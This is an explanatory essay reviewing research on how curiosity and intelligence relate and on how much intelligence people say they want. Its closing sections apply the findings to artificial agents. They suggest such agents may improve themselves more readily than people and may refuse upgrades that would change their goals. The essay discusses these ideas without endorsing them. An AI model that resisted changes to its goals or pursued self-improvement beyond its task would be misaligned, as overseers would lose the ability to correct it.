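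These differences are about what the ordinary correlations would predict, with no sign of a sudden rise in openness among the gifted. If "gifted" means the top 2%, or an IQ above about 130, the group averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for intelligence. A correlation of 0.20 to 0.25 would then put their average openness 0.48 to 0.61 standard deviations above the mean. If their openness scores are as widely spread as everyone else's, between a fifth and a quarter of them would be in the top tenth for openness.

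Anglim and colleagues also looked for a curved relation between personality and intelligence, and found minimal evidence of one. But a pattern confined to one person in a thousand would hardly affect their results, and the gifted adolescents are not that rare. The evidence also measures openness as a whole, which is only partly about curiosity. So it can't rule out a stronger link between intelligence and curiosity among people of Einstein's ability.

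### Why the link can look stronger than it is

Famous examples are misleading because famous people aren't a random sample. Imagine 10,000 people among whom intelligence and curiosity are unrelated, and only those in the top tenth for both make famous discoveries. There would be 100 such people, and anyone who read their biographies would conclude that brilliant people are always curious. The other 900 people in the top tenth for intelligence would have no biographies. In everyday life, people may also judge intelligence partly by curiosity, since someone who asks good questions seems clever.

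Questionnaires have a related problem. Some openness scales include statements about how intelligent people think they are, so these scales would correlate with intelligence even if curiosity did not. In the pooled data of Anglim and colleagues, one such scale correlated at 0.25 with intelligence, compared with 0.16 for the most widely used scale, which leaves such statements out. Intelligent people may also call themselves curious because teachers have always told them they are, and a questionnaire can't distinguish that from real curiosity.

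Studies with striking results may also be easier to publish. When Schweitzer and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, their estimate for general intelligence fell only from 0.23 to 0.21.

### Why the link can look weaker than it is

Imperfect measurement weakens correlations. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, and researchers correct a correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Anglim and colleagues used average reliabilities of about 0.85 for broad personality traits and 0.88 for intelligence, which raises the correlation between openness and intelligence from 0.17 to 0.20 (0.17/√(0.85 × 0.88)). Reliability averaged 0.77 for narrower traits, so the same correction would raise the correlation between interest in ideas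 and intelligence from 0.25 to about 0.30. With that correction, 22% of the most intelligent tenth would also be in the most curious tenth, instead of 19%.

The correction doesn't help if a test covers too little of intelligence. Openness had a correlation of 0.27 with intelligence in studies that used the Wechsler scale, a long and varied set of tests, but 0.13 in studies that used a single type of visual puzzle. The Wechsler figure comes from only about 3,200 people, but the difference suggests that quick tests miss part of the link.

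Many studies also recruit people who are unusually alike, such as university students. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* discusses non-random samples and the statistical corrections for a narrow range of ability. If the correlation in the whole population were 0.25, a study of only the more intelligent half would find about 0.15. Anglim and colleagues did not correct for this, because the necessary information is rarely available and they thought the effect was probably small.

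The link may also be harder to see when people want to make a good impression. Among people with something at stake, mostly job applicants, openness and intelligence correlated at only 0.06, compared with 0.18 in ordinary research. If every applicant claims to love learning, their answers don't show who really does. But applicants for the same job may also be similar in ability, which would lower the correlation even if they answered honestly.

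Finally, questionnaires cover what people usually do, while intelligence tests measure the best they can do. A brilliant person who spends every evening watching television still scores high on the test. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that measuring how well people think on an ordinary day might reveal a stronger link with curiosity.

### What the correlation leaves undecided

None of these questionnaires measures whether people want to be more intelligent. The correlations also don't show whether curiosity raises intelligence, intelligence raises curiosity, or something else raises both. Anglim and colleagues found that age and sex explain almost none of the link between openness and intelligence, but other shared causes, such as upbringing, could explain some of it.

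Anglim and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between intelligence and conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working. One might expect a positive correlation, because conscientious people put more effort into their education, and education raises intelligence. Anglim and colleagues suggest that the benefit may be too small to detect, or that less able people may work harder to keep up. If the second explanation is right, effort raises intelligence but low intelligence also raises effort, and the two effects cancel out. The correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and interest in ideas could also be the net result of several effects, so curiosity might raise intelligence by more than the correlation suggests, or not at all.

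## Studies of which comes first, curiosity or intelligence

Some researchers have followed people for years to see whether curiosity affects intelligence or the reverse. The most useful comparisons are between children who start out equally intelligent but differ in curiosity, and vice versa. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because genes or an encouraging parent could make a child curious at three and intelligent at eleven.

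### Four accounts of the link

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that people build up knowledge by investing their reasoning ability in learning. If two teenagers are equally quick but only one spends her evenings reading about astronomy, she will end up knowing more. Mussel (2022) explains that Phillip Ackerman later added personality traits such as openness to this investment theory. On this account, curiosity leads people to use their ability to gain knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at reasoning.

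According to the environmental enrichment hypothesis, curious children make their own environment more stimulating by exploring more, talking to more people and asking for more books, and this practice improves their reasoning as well as their knowledge.

The environmental success hypothesis reverses the order. Able people come to enjoy thinking because they succeed at it. A child who solves most of the puzzles she tries will probably ask for more, while one who keeps failing will find something else to do. *A General Theoretical Integrative Model of Individual Differences* combines a similar idea with investment theory. In its model, reasoning ability and introversion cause intellectual curiosity, which is a major cause of knowledge.

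Ziegler, Danay and colleagues (2012), in *Openness, Fluid Intelligence, and Crystallized Intelligence*, combine these ideas in a two-way model, in which openness improves reasoning through enrichment and good reasoning increases openness through success. In the model, openness also adds to knowledge, but mainly through reasoning, because people have to make sense of new experiences to learn from them. Ziegler, Schroeter and colleagues (2018), in *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest*, add that people's interests determine which subjects they put this effort into.

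| Account | What early curiosity should increase | What early reasoning ability should increase |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Enrichment | Reasoning and knowledge | No prediction |
| Success | No prediction | Curiosity |
| Two-way model | Reasoning, and through it knowledge | Curiosity and knowledge |

### Adventurous toddlers in Mauritius

The best-known evidence for enrichment comes from *Stimulation Seeking and Intelligence* (Raine, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002), which studied 1,795 children from two towns in Mauritius. Research assistants rated the children at age three on how readily they left their mothers to explore new toys, how much they talked to an assistant, how friendly they were, and how sociably they played in a sandbox. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for "stimulation seeking", which covers more than curiosity.

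Among the 1,244 children with both scores, stimulation seeking at age three had a correlation of 0.25 with IQ at age eleven. The top 15% of stimulation seekers had an average IQ of 104.5, compared with 92.7 for roughly the bottom 15%. This 12-point gap is the same finding as the correlation, though it looks larger. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two groups are about 3.1 standard deviations apart in stimulation seeking. Since the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, a correlation of 0.25 predicts a gap of 3.1 × 0.25 × 15, or about 12 points.

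Allowing for the parents' education and occupation reduced the correlation only to 0.21. But Raine and colleagues did not allow for how able the children already were at three, although they had tested this. Ability at three had a correlation of 0.36 with stimulation seeking and 0.30 with later IQ. These figures are enough to estimate the correlation among children who were equally able at three:

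(0.25 − 0.36 × 0.30) / √[(1 − 0.36²)(1 − 0.30²)] ≈ 0.16

Even this correlation is probably too high. Tests of three-year-olds are imprecise, so adjusting for their scores removes only part of the effect of real differences in ability. If 70% of the variation in the early scores reflected real differences, the correlation would fall to about 0.11.

The separate ratings are more favourable to curiosity, because exploration, the closest of the four to curiosity, predicted later IQ best. The same calculation leaves a correlation of about 0.18 for exploring toys, but only 0.09 for friendliness. Assistants rated friendliness during the ability test, so a child who was afraid of strangers could have done badly on both.

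That still doesn't show that exploring made the children more intelligent. Raine and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that children who explore get more exercise, which may help the brain, and that the same genes might affect both exploration and intelligence. They say that establishing the cause would require an experiment that encourages some young children to seek stimulation and compares them with others.

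### Babies who look longer when there is more to learn

de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, used a narrower measure of curiosity at an even younger age. Eight-month-old babies watched a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then in one of the four corners. Each sequence had a favourite corner, where the shape appeared 60%, 80% or 100% of the time.

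The researchers calculated the information gain from each appearance. For example, if a baby starts by giving each corner a 25% chance, and one appearance raises that corner to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, the gain is about 0.08 bits. Later appearances usually provide less information. The researchers counted a baby as more curious if its looking time followed the information gain more closely.

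Sixty of the children took an IQ test at three and a half. De Boer and colleagues had preregistered their analysis, recording the plan in advance, which helps to stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting whichever one works. They fitted a straight line, as planned, and found no reliable relation between curiosity and IQ. IQ rose by about 2 points for each standard deviation of curiosity, but a slope at least that far from zero would occur 27% of the time if there were no relation (*p* = 0.27).

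For their main analysis, the researchers fitted a flexible curve instead. It showed curiosity explaining 22% of the variation in IQ (*p* = 0.006). Almost all of this came from the most curious third of the babies. Curiosity explained 34% of the variation among those 20 babies and essentially none among the other 39. (The researchers had excluded one baby with an extreme score.) A simpler curve, which could only bend in one direction, explained 10%.

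In favour of the flexible model, De Boer and colleagues say they chose it before analysing the data and report that the original plan failed. The curve also fitted better than the straight line after a penalty for its extra flexibility. But they had not predicted the curve's shape, and its bend depends on 20 children, so a few unusual ones could have produced it. Dividing the babies into thirds doesn't provide independent confirmation, because the same babies produced the curve. After registering the plan, the researchers also changed how they measured curiosity and added the rule for excluding extreme scores.

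The size of the result is another reason to doubt it. Explaining 22% of the variation is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47. In Mauritius, a test of ability at three correlated only 0.30 with IQ at eleven, though over a longer period. It would be surprising if a few minutes of watching shapes at eight months were a better predictor.

However, the study's failure to find a straight-line relation is not good evidence that no relation exists, either. A study with 59 children would detect a true correlation of 0.25 only about half the time, and the straight-line result is compatible with any correlation from about −0.1 to 0.4. The study should therefore raise confidence in enrichment only slightly. Its most useful contribution is the new hypothesis that curiosity helps the most curious babies and makes little difference to the rest. A test of this hypothesis should use a larger group,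 and a more varied one, since in 93% of these families at least one parent had a higher education.

### Following both traits for years

Researchers can look for effects in both directions by measuring both traits repeatedly. Ziegler and colleagues did this with 173 people in the second part of their 2012 paper. According to *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, the results supported the enrichment hypothesis, because more open people improved more at reasoning, but not the success hypothesis, because better reasoners did not become more open.

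Mussel (2024) followed up to 1,964 young Germans for eight years, starting when most were still at school. They answered questions about curiosity and enjoyment of hard thinking up to six times, and took short tests of number series, visual puzzles and vocabulary up to four times. People one standard deviation higher in curiosity gained an extra 0.041 standard deviations in ability each year, which is about 0.6 IQ points a year, or 3 points over five years.

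In the other direction, the curiosity of more able people grew more slowly, by 0.053 standard deviations a year, which is the opposite of what the success hypothesis predicts. Mussel attributes this to a higher correlation between curiosity and ability on the first occasion (0.26) than later (0.14 to 0.18). He suggests that pupils may judge how much they enjoy thinking by how well they do at school, and do so less after they leave. If he is right, the result reflects a change in how people described themselves and is poor evidence against the success hypothesis.

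The gain in ability is the more interesting result, but it also has weaknesses. Mussel used each person's average curiosity over the whole period, so his analysis doesn't fully establish which came first. If a woman's ability rose early and this made her more curious later, her average curiosity would also rise. Curious people may also have tried harder each time they took the tests. Because vocabulary counted towards the ability score, some of the gain could be in knowledge.

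Surroundings seem to affect curiosity as well. Mussel found that people whose work or studies often required them to learn new things became slightly more curious over time, as did those who spent more of their leisure reading and learning. A demanding job could therefore raise both curiosity and intelligence without either affecting the other.

*Becoming a “Hungry Mind”*, a study of need for cognition during adolescence, supports the success hypothesis more. Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of which pupils belonged to the group that most enjoyed thinking. But the groups differed mainly in how much they enjoyed thinking at the start, not in how that changed, so we can infer little from this about what happened during adolescence. If success at thinking does make people enjoy it, much of the effect may occur before researchers start measuring.

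### Do curious people gain by doing more?

Enrichment also implies that curious people spend more time on activities that require thought, and that those activities account for their gains. Mussel tested this in a 2022 paper with people from the same German group. He measured curiosity and ability at the start, activities such as reading and training courses in 2018, and school and university grades in 2021.

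The first half of the prediction held, with a correlation of 0.27 between curiosity and later activities. Curious people also had better school grades, with a correlation of 0.20. But the activities did not explain the better grades. The correlations suggest that activities account for only about 0.03 of the 0.20, if they contribute at all. More able people were no more likely than others to seek out such activities (−0.02), which is some evidence against the success hypothesis.

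Mussel concluded that enrichment is not the process that connects curiosity with achievement. This is too strong, because about 71% of the people who reported school grades had earned them in or before 2018, the year Mussel asked about their activities. Activities after leaving school can't have caused the grades, so he had to assume that people had done similar things while they were still pupils. Also, only 279 people had complete data on curiosity, activities and school grades, far fewer than the headline figure of 1,964.

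Grades also depend on both knowledge and reasoning. Hogan and colleagues (2012) measured the two separately in people aged 64 to 68. More open people did better at reading, reasoning and memory over three rounds of tests. They were also more active, and more active people did better at reading but not at reasoning or memory. Being active therefore seems to explain part of the link between openness and reading, but it doesn't explain why open people reasoned better.

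The results for children are similarly mixed. Koerber and Osterhaus (2026), in *Faces and phases of epistemic curiosity in science learning*, followed 122 children through primary school and asked parents once how curious their child was. The children took annual tests of physics knowledge and of scientific reasoning, such as recognising a fair experiment. The researchers controlled for non-verbal intelligence and each child's kindergarten score on the same test.

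Curiosity predicted better scientific reasoning in the first and third years, but not in the fourth. Enjoyment of learning predicted physics knowledge in the first and third years and possibly in the fourth, where the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). This fits the idea that curiosity affects knowledge for longer than it affects reasoning, although in such a small group the differences between years could easily be due to chance. For half the children, parents rated curiosity in the second year, after the first-year tests that these ratings were supposed to predict. The researchers tested general intelligence only at the start, so they could not see whether it had grown.

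In de Boer and colleagues' study, curiosity predicted verbal comprehension, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, more clearly than any other part of the IQ test. The researchers suggest that curious babies may prompt their parents to talk to them more. The curves for the other parts had a similar shape, though, so the study doesn't show that curiosity affects only knowledge.

### How a loop can multiply a small advantage

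Most of the effects in these studies are small, but small effects can add up to large ones if they feed back on each other. In 2001, the economist William Dickens and the intelligence researcher James Flynn published a model of how this might happen, in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*. They wanted to explain why twin studies attribute most differences in adult IQ to genes, even though average scores in many countries had risen much faster than genes could change.

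Their example is basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, plays more, makes the school team and receives better coaching. He ends up far ahead of boys who started only a little behind him. In the same way, a girl who is slightly better at thinking may get harder lessons, cleverer friends and a more demanding job, all of which improve her thinking further.

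In its simplest form, the model is:

*M*ₜ = *a* + *k* · *M*ₜ₋₁

Here *M*ₜ is how far the person's ability is above average in year *t*, and *a* is a lasting advantage, for example from genes. The number *k* is the share of last year's advantage that comes back to the person through better surroundings. Suppose that *a* is 5 IQ points and *k* is 0.6:

| Year | Lasting advantage | Advantage from surroundings | Total above average |
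|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Eventually | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The advantage levels off because each year's increase is 60% of the one before. The final advantage is *a*/(1 − *k*), or 2.5 times the original 5 points. If *k* were 1, the person would gain another 5 points every year forever. If *k* were more than 1, each year's gain would be larger than the last, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

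In the model, by contrast, a temporary boost fades. If a child gains 5 points from a year in a special programme and then returns to ordinary surroundings, her advantage shrinks to 3 points the next year, then 1.8, then 1.1. This may be why, as Raine and colleagues note, the IQ gains from educational programmes for young children usually disappear by the age of eleven. They suggest that curiosity could have a more lasting effect because curious children keep enriching their surroundings. In the model, if a child's curiosity adds even 1 point every year, her advantage eventually settles at 2.5 points.

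However, curiosity can't be the main thing that keeps such a strong loop going. If curiosity and intelligence raised each other equally and nothing else connected them, a rise of one standard deviation in either would have to raise the other by about 0.13 standard deviations to produce a correlation of 0.25. A 10-point rise in intelligence would then raise curiosity a little, and the extra curiosity would raise intelligence by 0.13 × 0.13 of the original gain, or less than 0.2 points. This loop has a *k* of about 0.02, not 0.6. A stronger loop would have to run mostly through things that able people get whether or not they are curious, such as places in advanced classes.

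### What a year of school does

Dickens and Flynn's model assumes that better surroundings raise ability. The best evidence for this comes from schooling. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 results from 42 sets of data, which covered more than 600,000 people. The studies used three methods to separate the effect of education from the tendency of intelligent people to stay in education longer:

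| Method | IQ points gained per extra year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores earlier but then had different amounts of schooling | About 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a change in the law that made pupils stay at school longer | About 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | About 5.2 |

The changes in the law are especially useful because they gave pupils extra schooling regardless of how intelligent or curious they were. The cut-off dates share this advantage, but studies that use them mostly measure gains soon after the schooling, when pupils have just practised similar skills. Both reasoning and knowledge improved. It is less clear whether schooling improves a general capacity to think or several separate skills that the tests require.

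A randomised trial in Jamaica provides even firmer evidence, though for a much smaller and more unusual group. Researchers randomly assigned infants with stunted growth to two years of stimulating play, extra nutrition, both or neither. Walker, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested 95 of the 127 participants as adults and reported lasting benefits from the stimulation in *Cognitive, psychosocial, and behaviour gains at age 31 years*. The benefits may be smaller for children who already have plenty of food, toys and conversation.

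The Jamaican infants and the pupils affected by changes in the law had not chosen their new surroundings, so these studies support only one half of the enrichment hypothesis, that stimulating surroundings can raise ability. Mussel's results on activities suggest the other half, that curious people find or create such surroundings for themselves.

A school year has about 1,000 hours of lessons. Suppose a curious person reads for an extra half hour a day, about 180 hours a year, and that an hour of reading raises IQ as much as an hour of school. At 1.2 to 5.2 IQ points per school year, she would gain roughly 0.2 to 0.9 points a year. Reading for pleasure may raise IQ less than lessons do, because lessons are designed to be difficult. But the 0.6 points a year in Mussel's 2024 study is within this range, so an effect of that size is at least plausible.

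### Seeking interesting things and seeking to be cleverer

A three-year-old who leaves her mother to look at a new toy is interested in the toy, not in becoming more intelligent. If exploring does make her more intelligent, that self-improvement is a by-product.

Curiosity and a wish to be cleverer would sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose an amateur astronomer learns that reading about stars does nothing for her reasoning, but that an hour a day of dull exercises would improve it. This gives her a reason to switch to the exercises if she reads to become cleverer, but not if she reads out of curiosity. None of these studies gave people a choice like this.

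In a 2024 paper, Mussel asked people whether they thought personality could change, because those who think it can might be more likely to deliberately try to change their own. He expected them to become more curious over the years, but curiosity grew slightly faster in people who thought personality could hardly change. Believing that change is possible isn't the same as wanting it, and people's answers to these questions were not very stable. Still, the people in his study did not seem to need a belief that personality can change to become more curious.

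## What people say and do when offered more intelligence

Researchers have asked people how intelligent they would like to be and what they would do to become more intelligent. On average, people would like an IQ well above 100, but hardly anyone asks for as much intelligence as possible, and most refuse the more drastic methods. Very few studies have checked whether people who are already intelligent or curious have a stronger wish for more intelligence.

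### The IQ people would choose

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions what IQ they would have if they could choose. A diagram labelled 100 as average, 130 as above average and 160 as exceptionally gifted, and the researchers told people that the scale had no maximum. The average choice was 122.5, which about one person in 15 exceeds. In a second study of 5,650 people in 27 countries, national averages ranged from 120 in India to 134 in the United States.

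Since the scale had no top, nobody can say what share wanted the maximum. But only 0.3% of people in the first study and 0.6% in the second wrote a number above 228, which the researchers took to be the highest IQ ever recorded. (A few wrote more than 1,000, so the researchers counted all such answers as 228.)

People showed similar restraint about other good things. Only 29% of the first group wanted to live forever, even with a pill for eternal youth. Fewer than one in ten chose complete happiness, though more than a third chose perfect health.

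The labels on the diagram may have influenced the answers, since many people might settle for a score labelled "above average". And because an IQ is only a ranking, someone who asks for 122 may want the status of being cleverer than her neighbours as much as the mental ability itself.

### Pills, implants and embryos

Hornsey's question didn't say how people would become more intelligent, which makes a great difference. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people in four studies (*Preferences for psychological enhancements*, 2008) whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. People were much more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they are. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks the 19 traits by how fundamental people considered them. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness were among the least fundamental, and self-confidence,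 empathy and kindness were among the most. General intelligence was not on the list, but memory, concentration and mathematical ability were all in the less fundamental half.

Moral objections did not seem to explain the reluctance. People who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but not more willing to take it. People's views on enhancement probably aren't very settled either, since the wording of an advertisement could change them. When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling a person's true self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones.

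Brain implants are much less popular. In Pew Research Center's 2022 report *AI and Human Enhancement*, 78% of American adults said they would not want a chip that helped them process information faster and more accurately, and 20% said they would. This may be partly because few expected much benefit, as only 24% thought widespread use would improve people's decisions. Someone who refuses a chip because she doubts it works could still want to be more intelligent.

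Vanian (2022), writing in Fortune about the same survey of 10,260 people, said that six in ten Americans would consider an implant they could turn on and off. But Pew reported only that 59% would find widespread use more acceptable with an off switch, and a person can find implants more acceptable without wanting one.

People may be more willing to choose an advantage for their children. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), Michelle Meyer and her co-authors asked Americans to imagine that they were using IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, and that a safe extra service would raise their child's chance of getting into a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. More than four in ten would use a genetic test to choose an embryo for this purpose, according to Prospect's *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence* (2023). About 28%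 would edit the embryo's genes, according to MIT Technology Review (2023).

The benefit offered here was a college place, so these answers don't show whether parents want a cleverer child or a more successful one. A 2024 survey about screening embryos gives a hint. Harvard Medical School's list of the 12 traits, apparently in order of public approval, puts intelligence first and educational attainment seventh, though people can approve of a test without wanting to use it.

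The widest comparison of methods comes from Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*. They described several methods to 197 people in Austria, mostly young and well educated, and asked whether they would use each one to improve their cognitive abilities.

| Method | Share at least somewhat willing to use it |
|---|---|
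| Working memory training | 90% |
| Video games designed to improve thinking | 79% |
| Neurofeedback (learning to control one's own brain activity) | 72% |
| Weak electric currents through the scalp | 49% |
| Pills | 42% |
| Brain implant | 23% |

The figure for implants is close to Pew's, though the two groups were very different. Most people in the Austrian group would accept some way of becoming more intelligent, and they objected mainly to particular methods.

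### What people actually do

Saying yes to a training programme takes no effort, so what people do should be better evidence than what they say. But it is hard to tell from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve.

Some students take stimulants, such as medicines for attention deficit disorder, without a medical need. Grinschgl and colleagues cite estimates of how common this is that range from 2.3% to 55% of students. In the studies they review, students mostly wanted to stay awake, concentrate, remember more and get better marks. Some researchers argue that the real motives have more to do with mood, motivation and stress than with thinking. The effect wears off within hours, so a student who takes a pill before an exam is not seeking a lasting cognitive gain.

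Brain training looks like a clearer case because its users practise skills such as memory and attention for their own sake, though its popularity may not show that they want more intelligence. The apps Elevate and Lumosity each have more than 50 million users, but downloading an app takes little commitment, and many people may simply enjoy the games. The training also may not work, so people who want a better mind and have read the research might not use the apps. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues, 2023) reports that one well-known study found that practising working memory also improved reasoning, but later studies failed to reproduce that result.

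Education is by far the largest investment people make in their minds, and each year of it raises IQ by a few points at most. It also brings qualifications and usually higher pay. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that anyone can sit in on lectures at many top universities without enrolling, and so get much of the learning for free, yet hardly anyone does. He concludes that students are mainly paying for the certificate. This is good evidence that the certificate matters a great deal, but some students may want both the learning and the certificate, and learning is hard without deadlines, classmates and feedback.

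When Grinschgl and colleagues asked people in 2023 to explain their answers, 54% of the explanations for accepting a training method mentioned better cognitive abilities, while 16% mentioned a use such as study or work. These explanations seem to show that people wanted the ability itself more than a particular use for it, but the researchers had just described each method as a way to improve cognition, so better cognition was also the most obvious answer to give.

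### Whether intelligent or curious people want it more

If intelligence makes people want more intelligence, intelligent people should be keener on enhancement. But people who find thinking difficult might be keener, because they have more to make up for. Grinschgl and colleagues (2023) called these the "rich-get-richer" and "compensation" hypotheses, and said they knew of no earlier study that had tested them with an intelligence test. The direct evidence therefore comes from three groups of German speakers, 657 people in all, recruited by the same laboratory.

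The 2023 study tested 257 people online. More intelligent people were slightly more willing to use training methods, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for age. Intelligence was not reliably linked to willingness to use methods that involve taking a substance or altering the body, such as pills and implants.

The 2026 paper repeated the comparison in the laboratory with 203 people, and then with the 197 people described above:

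| Trait | Willingness to train | Willingness to use pills, currents or implants |
|---|---|---|
| Measured intelligence, first group | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Measured intelligence, second group | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Interest in science and analysis, first group | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Openness to experience, first group | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Novelty seeking, second group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Liking science fiction, first group | 0.23 | 0.31 |
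| Liking science fiction, second group | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The correlation between intelligence and willingness to train averages about 0.24, almost the same as its correlation with interest in ideas. This is some support for the rich-get-richer hypothesis. But more intelligent people were no keener than others on pills and implants, as they should have been if they simply wanted to be more intelligent.

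This has two plausible explanations. Intelligent people might want greater intelligence more but also worry more about medical risks, so the two effects cancel out. Or they might just like mental exercises. In the second group, 49% of the explanations for accepting a training method mentioned something attractive about using it, for example that it sounded fun, easy or familiar. If that is what draws intelligent people to training, the correlation is weak evidence about whether they want better minds. A study could distinguish between these explanations by giving people an intelligence test and then offering them an imaginary pill that was completely safe.

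The evidence on curiosity is similarly mixed. The closest measure of it was interest in science and analysis. In the first group, this was the only interest or personality trait that still predicted willingness to train when the researchers considered all the main predictors together. Among people who were alike on the other predictors, including interest in science, the more intelligent were hardly any keener to train. In the second group, intelligence still predicted willingness to train after allowing for age, sex and liking science fiction, but the researchers had not measured interest in science there.

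Broader measures were worse predictors. Openness predicted willingness to train in the 2023 study but not in 2026, and novelty seeking did not predict it. Liking science fiction was the most consistent predictor, which suggests that wanting a better mind depends partly on having encountered the idea in stories.

Some people may also accept an enhancement more out of curiosity about what it feels like than from a desire to be smarter. About 24% of the explanations for accepting a pill, electrical current or implant mentioned interest in enhancement or in the method, and one person said, "I would like to try it out of curiosity."

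Hornsey and colleagues asked about education but did not measure intelligence. In their first study, people one standard deviation higher in education chose an ideal IQ only about 2 points higher. Their actual IQs were probably higher by more than that, in which case the more educated people wanted a smaller increase, even though they named a slightly higher ideal. For example, a person with an IQ of 90 who would like 120 wants 30 more points, while a person with 115 who would like 124 wants only 9. More intelligent people may therefore want a higher level of intelligence but a smaller increase.

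### Weighing costs and risks

People may decline enhancement because the methods on offer aren't worth it. In the second Austrian group, 45% of the explanations for refusing a pill, electrical current or implant mentioned health, and 35% mentioned safety, including fears about losing control and personal data. For training, the most common objection was effort, at 41%. Bostrom's list includes these kinds of drawbacks, and they are sensible reasons to refuse methods with doubtful benefits.

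Price and risk can't easily explain the answers to Hornsey's question, though, because it mentioned neither. People may have thought of drawbacks themselves, such as loneliness, but the researchers did not ask.

If people hold back because of the drawbacks, their restraint is a poor guide to what a machine would do. A program might be able to add memory without surgery and remove it again if something went wrong. It would have to weigh different drawbacks, such as the danger that its goals would drift. The more easily and safely it could improve itself, the less it would behave like the people in these surveys.

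### Wanting to stay the same person

Riis and colleagues' results suggest that people also want to remain themselves. They would rather improve their memory than their kindness, and their most common worry was authenticity. In the Austrian group, 8% of the explanations for refusing a pill, current or implant were that the resulting achievements would not really be the person's own. Pew found a related fear among Americans, 51% of whom expected implants to often cause unwanted changes to the brain.

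An artificial agent could have a similar reason for caution. Everitt's realistic agent judges changes to itself by its present goals, so it would also accept a better memory more readily than a change to those goals. But it would be protecting only its goals, and need not care whether an achievement was authentic or whether the upgraded system was still the same individual. Human concern about identity therefore gives some reason to expect machines to refuse upgrades that might alter their goals, but not to expect them to refuse a faster processor.

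### The reversal test

People may also prefer their present level of intelligence just because they are used to it. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it:

1. Take somebody who thinks that raising people's intelligence would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it by a similar amount would be good.
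3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes that the present level is better than anything a little above or below it.
4. Ask her why. If she has no good reason, status quo bias is a likely explanation for her view.

It would be a surprising coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the best one, and even more surprising if each individual's level were best for them. Suppose one woman has an IQ of 95 and another has 115, and each would refuse to gain or lose ten points. They can't both be at the ideal level unless their circumstances differ in some relevant way.

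Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good answers to the test. Evolution may have struck a balance between the benefits of a trait and its drawbacks. Changing from one level to another may be expensive even if the new level is better, and the results may be hard to predict. They therefore added a second test, which removes some of these reasons:

1. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe treatment would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would approve of the treatment.
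2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear by itself. The treatment will still work, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poison arrived.
3. Ask whether the city should add a new poison to prevent this.

Almost nobody would say yes. But someone who opposed greater intelligence because she thought the original level was best should want the new poison. If she doesn't, she probably objected to the change, not to the higher level. She could still reply that adding poison is wrong in itself, or that the treatment carried risks worth taking only in an emergency.

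Pew found that only 20% of Americans wanted an implant to improve their own thinking, while 64% supported using implants to treat mental decline in old age. People seem happier to restore an ability than to add one, which status quo bias could explain. But supporting a treatment for other people is also easier than having an operation, and patients who are losing their memory have more to gain.

Hornsey's results suggest that the bias is at most part of the explanation. People in the Austrian studies put their own IQ at about 106 on average. If Hornsey's respondents rated themselves similarly, their ideal of 122.5 was about 16 points above their present level, whereas someone who simply preferred the status quo would have chosen no increase. The reversal test could still help examine where they stopped. Researchers could ask people who chose 122 whether they would give up 18 points if they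 woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 140. If most would keep the points, that would mean 122 was not really their ideal.

An artificial agent would have no particular reason to share people's status quo bias, unless it had picked it up from human writing or its training had rewarded leaving things alone. If the bias explains much of why people hold back, an agent without it would be more willing to improve itself than a person in the same position.

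### Wanting intelligence for something in particular

Perhaps most people have no general wish to be more intelligent and only want to solve particular problems. Some participants in the Austrian study wanted to be less forgetful or to learn more in less time. Others saw no point in enhancement because they were old or their jobs didn't demand much thinking. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that future studies look at how well people's abilities match the demands of their daily lives.

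Only about 39 of the 484 explanations people gave for refusing a method, or 8%, called the improvement unnecessary or undesirable. The share who felt this way could be higher, because people who had already objected to the surgery or the effort had no need to mention it.

A practical wish of this kind is enough for Bostrom's argument, which requires only that intelligence be useful. Such a wish would also explain why people choose a limited amount of intelligence. A person may feel that an IQ of 122 is enough for the work and life she wants. An artificial agent with modest tasks might stop improving for the same reason, but human moderation would be a poor guide to how much intelligence an agent would seek if it had an unbounded goal, such as calculating the digits of pi.

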